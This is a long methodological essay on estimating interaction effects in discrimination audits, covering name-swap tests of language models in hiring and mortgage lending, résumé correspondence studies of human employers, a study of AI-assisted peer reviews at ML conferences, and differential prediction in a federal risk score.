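The results describe one old model, and generalising from them is risky. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names, but every model they tested that was released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. The gap between men and women also changed direction. These are average gaps, and there is no reason to expect interactions to be more stable.

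A first name is also an imprecise signal. An Arabic name may suggest religion, migration or social class as well as ethnicity, and the experiment cannot separate them. It included no Arab women because they are so rare among the platform's developers. The profiles signalled gender more strongly than a name alone would. In the example profile of a woman, Marie, the headline also marks her as female, probably because French job titles often have masculine and feminine forms. The same experiment in English might therefore produce weaker gender effects.

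The results may also depend on the task. In a smaller test, Hoffmann and colleagues asked the model to rank three freelancers at a time. Skills became by far the most important feature, experience and reputation counted for less, and names counted for more than they had in scoring. The researchers warn that ranking may amplify biases that look negligible in scores.

The comparison is weak evidence for that possibility. They measured each feature's importance as its share of the total, so when experience loses importance, the shares of other features rise even if their effects stay the same. The shares also ignore the sign of each effect, so they do not show which names gained. The ranking prompt printed in the appendix is a copy of the scoring prompt, which asks about a single freelancer, so it is unclear what the model was told to do.

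An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested this difference in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* by sending 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. The advantage in ratings reappeared at about half its published size. In hiring, any penalty from ranking was smaller than the published one. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured, so auditors who use rankings need to randomise the order.

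The results for developers did not fully hold in another occupation either. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the scoring for writers of web content designed to rank well in search engines, a field where most freelancers on the platform are women. Skills mattered much more, women scored significantly lower than European men on average, and men with Arabic names scored slightly higher. The researchers report average effects for this occupation rather than interactions, so the results do not show whether the same shortfall lowers women's scores more than men's.

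### Race and credit scores in mortgage decisions

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) found a much larger interaction in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, where they asked GPT-4 Turbo to act as a mortgage lender. They took 1,000 real American loan applications and made six versions of each, pairing a label of Black or White with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. The model recommended whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications and at what interest rate. The regression compares versions of the same application, so differences in income or loan size between applicants cannot affect the estimated racial gap.

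At the average credit score, the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often (standard error 0.5) and suggested an interest rate 0.35 percentage points higher (0.01). The penalty for a lower credit score also depended on race. The table shows the effect of a score one standard deviation (about 61 points) lower.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Difference (standard error) |
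|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, percentage points | −1.9 | −6.7 | −4.8 (0.5) |
| Interest rate, percentage points | +0.63 | +0.75 | +0.11 (0.01) |

The racial gap therefore widens as credit scores fall. At a score of 654, the approval gap is 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap is 0.47 points. Extending the same line to the ends of the range gives an approval gap of about 14 points at a score of 640 and under 3 points at 790. These differences are statistically significant and large in practice. Bowen and colleagues calculate that a Black borrower with a score of 654 and an average-sized loan would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than a White borrower with the same application.

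The result for interest rates is firmer than the one for approvals, because whether the approval gap widens depends partly on how one measures it. When the researchers analysed approvals with a logistic regression, which measures gaps in log odds instead of percentage points, the interaction was 0.167 (standard error 0.115), which is not significant. It rose to 0.270 (0.122) when they added each applicant's debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

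The gap was also wider for applicants with more debt relative to their income. But the researchers took the debt figures from the real applications rather than assigning them, so another feature of those loans could explain this. The credit score result does not have this problem, because every application appears with all three scores.

The results depended heavily on how the prompt conveyed race. The main experiment stated the applicant's race explicitly, which lenders would not normally do when using a model. When the researchers used distinctively Black or White names instead, the gap in approvals shrank to 1.3 percentage points. The interaction for interest rates fell from 0.114 to 0.052 (0.012), so a lower credit score raised the rate by 7% more for applicants with Black names. This relative difference is close to those in the freelance audit, so stating race explicitly may explain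 at least part of the contrast between the two studies.

The researchers ran the main experiment in April 2024 on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. When they repeated it three months later, the average gap in interest rates had grown to 0.44 points, but the interaction had fallen to 0.060 (0.013), about half its earlier size. All eight models they tested suggested higher rates for Black applicants on average, but the interactions varied more, and two models showed none for approvals. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias removed the interaction for approvals and cut the one for interest rates from 0.114 to 0.035.

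A more recent mortgage audit found no such gaps. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was Black or White. Their regression multiplied race by each of 20 credit-score bands, and they report parity in both the model's decisions and its confidence in them. But with about 75 pairs in each band, a gap of a few percentage points in one band would be hard to detect.

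A model that treats names equally may still treat other signals of race unequally. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) varied the neighbourhood, including its share of minority residents, instead of the name. Three of the four small models they tested denied significantly more applications from minority neighbourhoods. The largest gap, 20.6 percentage points for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, came from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models on which Tripathy and Buckmann had repeated their main tests. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the gap depends on the applicant's finances.

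### Group by qualification in later hiring audits

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the broadest later test of unequal penalties. In it, 29 models chose between pairs of invented candidates for 177 American occupations, making 70,800 choices each. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Twenty of the models had been further trained to follow instructions and human preferences, as commercial chatbots are.

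For those 20 models, the table shows how much each qualification raises the log odds of being chosen. The reference candidate is a White man without a disability, and standard errors are in brackets.

| | Reference candidate | Extra for women | Extra for Black candidates | Extra for disabled candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skills, per standard deviation | 0.192 | +0.129 (0.015) | +0.118 (0.017) | +0.138 (0.018) |
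| Work experience, per year | 0.513 | +0.021 (0.003) | +0.009 (0.003) | −0.008 (0.002) |

Wang and colleagues describe the positive interaction terms as a more generous reward for qualifications, but the same terms also imply a heavier penalty for lacking them. If general skills fall by one standard deviation, the odds of being chosen drop by 17% for the reference man and by 27% for a White woman without a disability. Women have an overall advantage of 0.119 log odds in the models' choices, which roughly disappears for women whose skills are one standard deviation below average.

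These differences in the effect of skills are far larger, relative to the main effect, than those in the freelance audit. But the differences for experience are only 2% to 4%, and those for school grades are not significant. The figures for skills also need checking, because Wang and colleagues standardised skills before comparing the two candidates in a pair. If they did this across all occupations at once, a preference for women that is stronger in highly skilled occupations would look like a steeper reward for skill. Standardising within each occupation would separate the two.

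They also looked at candidates with no work experience, whose résumés gave the models no evidence of general skills. They write that the models add a further penalty for all three groups, but the estimate for Black candidates, −0.019 (0.018), is not significant. The other estimates are −0.040 (0.015) for women and −0.050 (0.016) for disabled candidates. All three are small compared with the effect of having no work experience in the reference group. For someone with 16 years of education, average grades and no technology skills, having none lowers the log odds by about 2.1, beyond the usual effect of fewer years.

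Chupilkin ran a similar experiment but did not test whether lacking a degree lowers ratings more for some groups than for others. In that experiment, 18 models rated applicants for credit, jobs and housing, and White men without a degree received the lowest average rating of eight groups in all three. In hiring they scored 92.71 out of 100, 3.66 points below Black women with a degree. On average the models added 0.37 points for women, 1.14 for Black applicants and 2.13 for a degree. These add up to 3.64, almost the entire gap, so the gap does not show that White men receive a larger penalty for lacking a degree.

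Despite that close match, a degree could still count more for one group than another. Suppose, leaving gender aside, that White applicants score 90 without a degree and 93 with one, while Black applicants score 92 and 93. A degree is then worth three points to White applicants and one point to Black applicants. If the scores were instead 90 and 92 for White applicants and 91 and 93 for Black applicants, a degree would be worth two points to both. In both cases, a degree adds two points on average, Black applicants score one point higher on average, and White applicants without a degree score three points less than Black applicants with one. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor has to estimate the effect of a degree separately for each race or add the interaction term.

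## Field experiments on human employers

Audits that swap the names on a résumé copy a method first used on human employers. In a *correspondence study*, researchers answer real job advertisements with fictitious applications and assign the names at random, so that the groups differ on average only in their names. The score is usually whether an application gets a *callback*, which is an employer's invitation to an interview or request to talk. This score has only two values, so its average is the share of applications that get a callback.

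Because each employer can receive only a few test applications, researchers have to pool many employers, and their estimates of interactions are far less precise than those from tests of language models.

### Do better résumés help everyone equally?

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They adapted real résumés, sorted them into a better and a weaker pool, and added extras such as honours, certificates or computer skills to the better ones. Most employers received two résumés from each pool. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as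 Emily Walsh.

Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%. This average gap of 3.2 percentage points is highly significant and about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. The table splits the callback rates by résumé quality. The standard errors and the bottom row are calculated from the published rates and the number of résumés in each cell (1,212 weaker and 1,223 better for each racial group of names).

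| | Weaker résumé | Better résumé | Gain (standard error) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 8.50% | 10.79% | 2.29 (1.20) | 0.056 |
| Black names | 6.19% | 6.70% | 0.51 (1.00) | 0.61 |
| White minus Black | 2.31 | 4.09 | 1.78 (1.56) | 0.25 |

The standard error of a callback rate p among n résumés is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the four cells it is 0.80, 0.89, 0.69 and 0.71 points. The standard error of the difference in gains is the square root of the sum of their squares, 1.56 points. The difference is 1.1 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to +4.8 points. Better résumés may have helped White applicants much more, equally, or slightly less.

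With weaker résumés and Black names each coded 1, λ is +1.78, which means a lighter penalty for Black names. Black applicants lost less from a weaker résumé because a better one had helped them so little. A group can therefore face a lighter penalty and still be at a large overall disadvantage.

The calculation treats all callbacks as independent, although most employers received four résumés. Some employers call many applicants and others call none, but these differences largely cancel out of the interaction when each employer receives one résumé of every type. The published counts of callbacks per advertisement imply a correlation of about 0.4 between two callbacks from the same employer. If this correlation is the same for every pair of résumés, the standard error falls to about 1.2 and the p-value to about 0.14, which is still far from significant.

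### One significant gain and one non-significant gain

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested separately whether better résumés raised callbacks for White names and for Black names. They called the increase for White names significant, although its p-value is slightly above 0.05, and the increase for Black names not significant. They did not test the difference between the two increases. Yet they write in the abstract that callbacks respond more to résumé quality for White names, and in the introduction that the racial gap widens with quality. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised experiments, repeats the contrast in its summary, reporting 30% more callbacks for better résumés with White names and no significant increase for those with Black names.

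Gelman and Stern (2006) described this mistake in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. The problem is not only that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary. Even p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two identical experiments come from estimates that differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, according to the blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). In the résumé experiment, a true gain of 1.4 points for both kinds of name would lie within one standard error of each estimate.

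Such split results are common even when the effect is the same in both groups. Suppose a treatment works equally well for men and women, and the test in each group has a 50% chance of detecting it. Exactly one of the two tests will then be significant half the time, as *p value variability and subgroup testing* explains. It is also common to mistake a split result for evidence of a difference. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who compared a treatment's effects on males and females tested the interaction only 29% of the time. Otherwise, they most often pointed to a p-value below 0.05 in one sex but not the other.

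### Other evidence from the same experiment

Bertrand and Mullainathan also measured quality a second way, using a random third of the résumés to estimate which characteristics attracted callbacks, then splitting the rest into better and worse résumés at the median predicted callback rate. Better résumés raised the callback rate by 6.42 percentage points for White names and 3.23 for Black names, and both gains are significant. The difference is 3.19 points, with a standard error of 1.96 (p = 0.10). This is stronger evidence of unequal gains than the first comparison, but still not conclusive. The contrast also depends on the scale and is less striking as a ratio, since better résumés multiplied callbacks by 1.89 for White names and 1.60 for Black names.

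Separate regressions by race give similar results. At the average of eight years' experience, the coefficients imply that another year raised the callback rate by about 0.7 percentage points for White names and roughly 0.2 for Black names. The main experience coefficients differ by slightly more than two standard errors, so the difference may be real. But experience is one of nine characteristics, and the published coefficients are rounded too heavily for a precise test. Together, the characteristics do predict callbacks for Black names (p = 0.008), so it would be wrong to conclude that employers ignored Black applicants' credentials.

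The researchers did use interaction terms for addresses, which they had assigned at random. Applicants from neighbourhoods with more college graduates received more callbacks, and the interaction with Black names was close to zero (−0.002, standard error 0.048). They concluded that Black applicants gained no more than White applicants from a better address. However, the effect for White names was only 0.053, so the confidence interval is consistent with either no benefit to Black applicants or more than twice the White benefit.

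The claim about résumé quality matters because Bertrand and Mullainathan use it to judge theories of discrimination. One theory is that employers treat race as a stand-in for skills they cannot see. Good credentials should then help Black applicants more, and the researchers count their result against that theory. They suggest instead that busy employers may stop reading when they see a Black name. They also warn that training programmes alone may not close the racial gap. The experiment establishes the average gap, but these arguments also depend on good credentials helping the two groups unequally, and its evidence for that is weak.

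Because of random assignment, neither the average gap nor the interaction can come from Black applicants having worse résumés. But "quality" combined several features, and the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. The better résumés had about one more year of experience, 92% of them listed an email address against 3% of the weaker ones, and 79% mentioned volunteering against 3%. The researchers also kept the improvements small so that nobody would look overqualified, which left only small gains to compare.

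### Do callback gaps depend on the job's tasks?

Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, ran a much larger experiment that tested interactions with features of the job. They sent 36,880 applications, four to each of 9,220 advertisements, across the United States in 2016 and 2017. The fictitious applicants were new college graduates with names that suggested White, Black or Hispanic men or women. The researchers matched each advertisement to one of 175 occupations and used government data to rate the occupation's tasks.

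Black men received callbacks 2.1 percentage points less often than White men overall (standard error 0.5), and Black women 1.4 points less often (0.5). The gap for Black men was 5.1 points (1.3) in management jobs and 1.7 (0.8) in office and administrative jobs, a significant difference. For Black women the gap was 4.6 points (1.5) in management and 1.6 (1.0) in sales. Only the management gap is significant, but the 3.0-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 1.8, and Braun and colleagues correctly do not mark it as significant.

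They then replaced the job categories with two task ratings. The first covers analytical and interpersonal work, where employers may have to rely on their own judgement of an applicant. The second covers routine mental work, where tests and certificates are easier to use. The table shows how each group's callback rate, relative to White men's, changes when a rating rises by one standard deviation. A negative number means a larger disadvantage. Standard errors are in brackets.

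| Percentage points | Analytical and interpersonal | Routine | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups together | −0.5 (0.5) | +0.7 (0.4) | −1.2 (0.6) |
| Black men | −0.7 (0.7) | +0.9 (0.6) | −1.6 (0.8) |
| Black women | −0.8 (0.7) | +0.4 (0.6) | −1.2 (0.8) |
| White women | +0.1 (0.7) | +1.9 (0.5) | −1.8 (0.8) |

The signs mostly fit the theory that gaps grow where employers use more judgement, but the evidence for a specifically racial pattern is weak. The clearest interaction is for White women.

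The standard errors are also too small. All advertisements in an occupation share the same task ratings, and five occupations supply 52% of the variation behind the combined estimate of −1.2. When Braun and colleagues used a test that accounts for this, the estimate's p-value rose from just under 0.05 to 0.15. An auditor who interacts group with a job feature faces the same problem, because thousands of applications add little information about the interaction if they cover only a few kinds of job.

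Researchers assigned the names at random, so the callback gap *within* each kind of job reflects employers' responses to the names. But nobody assigned tasks to jobs at random, so something other than the tasks could cause the gap to vary between kinds of job. Comparing applicants for the same advertisement removes anything that affects all four applicants equally, such as a shortage of openings, but not other features of the job that affect one group more than another.

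Jobs with more analytical and interpersonal work also tend to pay more and require more education. Braun and colleagues therefore added interactions between group and the occupation's pay, education level and required preparation, the kind of control Simonsohn recommends. The estimate became −1.4 (0.7), with a p-value of 0.036 on the stricter test. This makes those three explanations less likely, but the type of firm or the competition for the job could still affect the estimate.

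Braun and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters at 108 large companies. They report that racial gaps were larger in jobs involving customers or manual skills, but that the relationship between tasks and racial gaps was no longer significant in comparisons within the same company.

### Randomly assigned credentials

Braun and colleagues put more weight on a test of credentials, in which they assigned each credential to applicants at random and independently of the others. This is closer to testing whether employers penalise the same shortfall more in one group. They split jobs at the median of an index of how much hiring depends on judgement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more each credential raised callbacks for the other five groups combined than for White men.

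| | Low-judgement jobs | High-judgement jobs | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internship in sales or client work | +4.1 (1.5) | −0.1 (1.3) | −4.2 (1.9) |
| Programming and data skills | +3.7 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.6) | −3.9 (2.4) |
| Study abroad | +0.4 (1.4) | −0.2 (1.3) | −0.6 (1.9) |

In low-judgement jobs, then, the penalty for lacking the internship was 4.1 points larger for the other groups than for White men. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, by contrast, a weaker résumé appeared to hurt White applicants more. The two results need not conflict, because the experiments differ in their jobs, credentials and groups, and the more recent one includes White women among the disadvantaged.

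The contrast between the two kinds of job is less certain. Programming and data skills have a significant interaction in low-judgement jobs and none in high-judgement jobs, but the 3.9-point difference between the two is not significant. The three differences in the last column are jointly significant at p = 0.048, but the p-value rises to 0.082 when the test allows for similarities within occupations. The credentials were randomly assigned but the kind of job was not, so something other than judgement could explain why the credentials helped more in some jobs.

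Averaged over the two kinds of job, the internship raised callbacks for the other groups by about 2.0 points more than for White men. Its average benefit across all applicants was 1.1 points, and White men were about a sixth of applicants. White men with the internship must therefore have had a callback rate roughly half a point lower than White men without it. That difference may be chance, but the interaction reflects both the lack of an average benefit for White men and a gain for everyone else.

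## Records of real decisions and outcomes

An auditor who has only past decisions cannot assign names at random, as researchers can in an experiment. If the groups differ in something that affects the penalty for a mismatch, like seniority in the earlier example, a regression can show unequal penalties even when the decision-maker applied the same standard to both groups.

### AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

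Machine learning conferences choose papers partly by other researchers' ratings. Many authors and reviewers now write with help from a language model. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) tested whether AI-assisted reviews are especially favourable to AI-assisted papers. The answer matters in practice because ICML, a leading conference, introduced a rule for 2026 that pairs authors with reviewers according to how much AI use they declare.

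The researchers collected more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. They compared the word frequencies in each text with those in known human and AI writing, and labelled a text AI-assisted if they estimated that AI had produced more than 15% of it, and human otherwise. Their main results come from ICLR, which keeps rejected papers public. About 95% of the papers available from the other two conferences had been accepted.

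The table shows the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |
| Difference | −0.97 | −0.59 | +0.38 |

Here the rating is the score, AI-assisted papers are the group coded 1, and AI help with the review takes the place of the mismatch. Both kinds of paper received higher ratings in AI-assisted reviews, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. In a regression on 74,414 pairs that controlled for the paper's subject area, the interaction was +0.376 (95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.532).

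Human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers 0.97 points below human papers, while AI-assisted reviewers rated them only 0.59 points below. The interaction would be the same whether AI-assisted reviewers were lenient toward AI-assisted papers or human reviewers were harsh on them.

The estimate is unlikely to be due to chance, even though only 685 pairs combine an AI-assisted paper with an AI-assisted review and the ratings of AI-assisted papers vary more than those of other papers. Allowing for that extra variation raises the standard error from 0.080 to about 0.087, but the estimate is still more than four standard errors from zero. Confounding is the greater worry, because authors and reviewers chose whether to use AI.

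### Comparisons within papers and among accepted papers

Most papers receive three or four reviews, so Sharma and colleagues could compare AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, 10,945 papers had at least one of each, and 405 of these were AI-assisted. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were higher than those in human reviews by 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and by 0.244 points for human papers. The difference between these two gaps is 0.096 points (p = 0.058), about a quarter of the regression estimate.

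Nobody disputes that AI-assisted reviews are generally lenient. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an earlier analysis of ICLR reviews, which also found that AI-assisted reviews scored the same paper about 0.14 points higher than human reviews did. The question is whether AI-assisted papers benefit more from this leniency than other papers do.

The p-value of 0.058 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.12. The test also compares ranks rather than means, and the researchers give no confidence interval for the +0.096. If the p-value came from an ordinary comparison of means, the standard error would be about 0.06 and the interval would run from roughly −0.02 to +0.22. The data are therefore consistent with either no extra kindness or a moderate amount.

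When the researchers repeated the regression on accepted ICLR papers only, the interaction was +0.134, with an interval from −0.120 to 0.387. This is not significant, but the interval includes the original +0.376. Acceptance also depends on the ratings, so keeping only accepted papers removes many of the low human ratings that made AI-assisted reviews look generous. The estimate could therefore shrink even if the favouritism were real. Within accepted papers, the difference was +0.121, slightly larger than for all papers, though only 94 of these papers were AI-assisted.

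Sharma and colleagues conclude that the interaction between AI-assisted reviews and AI-assisted papers is spurious. They found that AI-assisted reviews rate weak papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews do, but rate better papers about the same. AI-assisted papers are more often weak, so they would gain more from this leniency even if reviewers ignored whether AI had helped write them.

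### How an omitted interaction creates a false one

In regression terms, their explanation is that a product is missing, namely review type multiplied by paper quality. Adding quality as an ordinary control would not solve the problem, just as adding firm size did not in the earlier simulation of newspaper coverage. Beiser-McGrath and Beiser-McGrath (2020), in the supplement to *Problems with products?*, derive the size of the bias:

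bias in λ = μ × γ

μ is the coefficient the omitted product should have had. γ comes from a second regression, which has the omitted product on the left and all the terms of the original regression on the right. It is the coefficient on the original interaction. If either number is zero, there is no bias from this source.

With 0/1 variables, if weak and strong papers are equally likely to get an AI-assisted review, γ is the difference between the two groups' shares of weak papers. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper and used its rating to measure quality. By this measure, 173 of 333 AI-assisted papers were weak (52%), compared with 2,595 of 9,436 human papers (27.5%). If the leniency towards weak papers is 0.45 points, the bias is 0.45 × 0.245 = 0.11 points, less than a third of the +0.376.

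The comparison within papers also suggests that leniency explains only part of the +0.376. Comparing reviews of the same paper does not remove leniency, because AI-assisted reviewers still rate a weak paper higher than human reviewers do, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. The +0.096 therefore includes any such leniency, and the fall from +0.376 to +0.096 must have another cause.

One possible explanation is that reviews of different types went to papers of different quality. Suppose all reviewers rate every paper at its true quality, and human papers average 5.1 whoever reviews them. AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews average 4.5, and those that got human reviews average 4.2. The regression will show an interaction of +0.3, even though no reviewer treated any paper differently. Comparing reviews within papers removes this kind of confounding.

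In the published results, the interaction is +0.344 in 2024 and +0.360 in 2025, but +0.376 when the researchers combine the two years, which is higher than either. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of reviews that were AI-assisted rose from 15.5% to 26.7%, and the rating gap between AI-assisted and human papers narrowed from 1.06 to 0.90 points. AI-assisted reviews were therefore more common in the year when AI-assisted papers did relatively well. This is enough to explain why the combined estimate is higher, and adding an interaction between year and paper type to the regression would remove the excess.

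The other possible explanation is the change of sample, since papers that received both kinds of review may be unusual. Running the original regression on the same 10,945 papers would help show how much of the fall is due to the change of sample.

A curved relationship can cause the same bias as an omitted interaction. Suppose a hiring model deducts more for the third missing year of experience than for the first, in every group. If one group's candidates are usually missing more years, a regression that assumes a straight line may make it look as if the model penalises each missing year more heavily in that group. Beiser-McGrath and Beiser-McGrath show that the bias can arise even when no two variables are correlated, unless the data meet stricter conditions, which randomised experiments can satisfy.

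Beiser-McGrath and Beiser-McGrath found that only ten of 39 recent political science papers that tested an interaction or a curved relationship included such terms among the controls. Feigenberg and colleagues re-estimated 205 interactions from 17 papers in the *American Economic Review*. In about 60% of the papers, adding the omitted terms changed most of the estimates by more than 100%.

### Is the interaction really spurious?

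A single regression could test the leniency explanation directly. Let R be 1 for an AI-assisted review, P be 1 for an AI-assisted paper, and Q be the paper's quality:

rating = paper's own intercept + δ·R + λ·(R·P) + μ·(R·Q) + error

The separate intercept for each paper absorbs everything its reviews have in common, including P and Q. If leniency towards weak papers is the whole explanation, μ will be negative and λ will be zero. Sharma and colleagues do not report this regression. Their main regression controls for subject area without multiplying it by review type, so it also does not test whether AI-assisted reviewers are more lenient in some fields.

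Q is hard to measure. One reviewer's rating is a rough guide to quality, so controlling for it would remove only part of the leniency, and λ could stay above zero even if the explanation were right. Averaging several held-out reviews would help. But if human reviewers dislike prose that sounds like AI, they will underrate good AI-assisted papers, and averaging more reviews will not correct that error.

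The extra term can also reduce precision. Simonsohn cites a study that found that domestic violence rises by about 10% after a local American football team loses a game it was expected to win. More people watch such games, so viewing figures might explain the rise. When the researchers added the product of viewing figures and the game's result to the regression, the estimate fell only from 0.100 to 0.095, but its standard error rose from 0.031 to 0.056.

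Sharma and colleagues split the papers by the rating of the held-out review and repeated the comparison within papers, rather than fitting an interaction with quality. The last column gives one-tailed p-values.

| Rating in the held-out review | AI-assisted papers | Extra kindness to AI-assisted papers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | +0.038 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 66 | +0.082 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 65 | −0.090 | 0.52 |
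| 8 or higher | 29 | +0.369 | 0.14 |

The groups are small, which weakens the researchers' claim that the lack of any significant difference confirms the interaction is spurious. If the gap between AI-assisted and human ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across papers, the standard error is at least 0.11 in the first row and 0.28 in the last. The estimate for the best papers is almost as large as the original interaction, and its confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to +0.9.

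The average of the four differences, weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers, is +0.05. This is about half the earlier +0.096, as we would expect if leniency explained part of the difference within papers. But the standard error is about 0.08, so the true average could easily be zero or as large as +0.096.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the original regression separately at each level of quality. The interaction was about +0.1 for the weakest papers, +0.5 for those rated 5 or 6, and +0.2 for the best, and was significant only for the middle group. If leniency towards weak papers fully explained the overall interaction, the interaction should be close to zero at every level. The researchers first attribute the overall interaction to papers of middling quality, which fits these estimates, but in their conclusions they attribute it to low-quality papers.

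The middle result is not strong evidence of favouritism either, because these regressions again compare different papers. Within papers, the differences at the same levels are only +0.082 and −0.090. Splitting data into bins does not guarantee a sound test of an interaction. In an example on the blog Data Colada, the estimated effect of an entrance exam score fell from 0.25 among the least experienced applicants to 0.18 among the most experienced. Omitted variable bias, which the bins had not removed, caused this false decline.

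The other conferences are a further check because nearly all their available papers were accepted. Since the conferences use different rating scales, the table gives each regression estimate both in points and as a share of the standard deviation of human reviewers' ratings of human-written papers.

| | Interaction (95% interval) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, all papers | +0.376 (0.221 to 0.532) | 0.22 |
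| ICLR, accepted papers | +0.134 (−0.120 to 0.387) | 0.10 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | +0.281 (−0.139 to 0.701) | 0.23 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | +0.183 (0.017 to 0.348) | 0.25 |
| ICML 2025 | +0.085 (−0.107 to 0.278) | 0.11 |

Sharma and colleagues describe the NeurIPS and ICML results as null, but the NeurIPS 2025 estimate is significant (p = 0.031) and, relative to the spread of ratings, as large as the original ICLR estimate. The precision-weighted average of the last four rows is 0.16 standard deviations (standard error 0.06). The interaction therefore does not disappear among accepted papers, although these regressions could be confounded in the same way as the first.

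An experiment with reviews written entirely by AI avoids some of this confounding, because the researchers chose which papers to review. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, review 60 AI-assisted and 480 human papers from ICLR 2025. Its ratings were higher than the human reviewers' by 2.25 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 for human papers, a difference of +0.625 (p = 0.002). But GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, and a reviewer who gave every paper the same rating would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.97 points, because human reviewers rate them that much lower. Among accepted papers, the differences were between −0.04 and +0.03 at all three conferences. This supports the researchers' explanation in the case of fully automated reviews, but people who use AI to help with a review may behave differently.

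Most of the +0.376 is probably not favouritism, but the evidence does not rule out a preference of around 0.1 points. Leniency towards weak papers does not account for most of the original estimate.

### Does a score predict equally well for each group?

Some records also show what happened later, such as how well a person did the job or whether the police arrested them again. The auditor can then put this outcome on the left of the regression and the score on the right:

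outcome = α + θ·Group + δ·score + λ·(score·Group) + error

If θ and λ are both zero, people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. If either differs from zero, psychologists call this *differential prediction* or *predictive bias*. An audit of penalties instead uses the score as the dependent variable and tests what lowers it. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

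The table shows the results the second kind of regression would give for the opening example, depending on how much the skill really matters. We assume that job performance is on the same scale as the score.

| | Penalty in the score | Real loss of performance | Change in performance per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skill matters equally* | | | |
| Group A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Group B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
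| *Skill matters more in group B* | | | |
| Group A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Group B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

If the skill matters equally in both groups, λ is −0.42, because the heavier penalty in group B spreads its scores too far apart and flattens the slope. If the skill matters more in group B, the unequal penalties are accurate and λ is zero. In that case, a model that took two points off in both groups would pass an audit of penalties but fail the prediction test, with a slope of 1.5 in group B and 1.0 in the other group.

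The usual standard for this test goes back to Cleary (1968), who studied whether college entrance tests predicted grades equally well for Black and White students. By this standard, an entrance test is biased if a single regression line for everyone consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for one group. Cleary found this pattern at one of three colleges, where Black students earned lower grades than the common line predicted.

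Later studies of employment and admissions tests mostly found similar slopes and small differences in intercept. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) used simulations to argue that typical studies were unlikely to detect unequal slopes and that measurement error exaggerated the differences in intercept.

To illustrate the second problem, suppose ability predicts performance identically in two groups, point for point, but average ability is one point lower in group B. Suppose also that luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in test scores within each group. Among people with the same score, those in group B will then perform 0.2 points worse on average, because their scores are more likely to include good luck. A regression would show a gap in intercepts even though the test works the same way in both groups.

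Mattern and Patterson (2013) replied using records of more than 475,000 college students and found only small differences in slope and intercept after correcting for such problems. Aguinis and colleagues later responded that the differences vary from college to college, so averaging across colleges can hide them.

### Race and a federal risk score

Skeem and Lowenkamp's *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016) applied Cleary's standard to the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people after a federal conviction. The tool adds up scores on 15 items covering criminal history, work and education, social ties, drugs and alcohol, and motivation to change, for a maximum of 18 points.

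The researchers started with 48,475 Black and White offenders and followed each for at least a year. Because the groups differed in age, sex and type of offence, they matched each Black offender with a White one on all three, leaving 33,074 people. In this matched sample, 31% of Black offenders were arrested again and 9% were arrested for violence, compared with 24% and 6% of White offenders.

They then fitted logistic regressions with and without the product of race and score. The table shows how much adding the product improved the fit. The p-values are calculated from the published test statistics.

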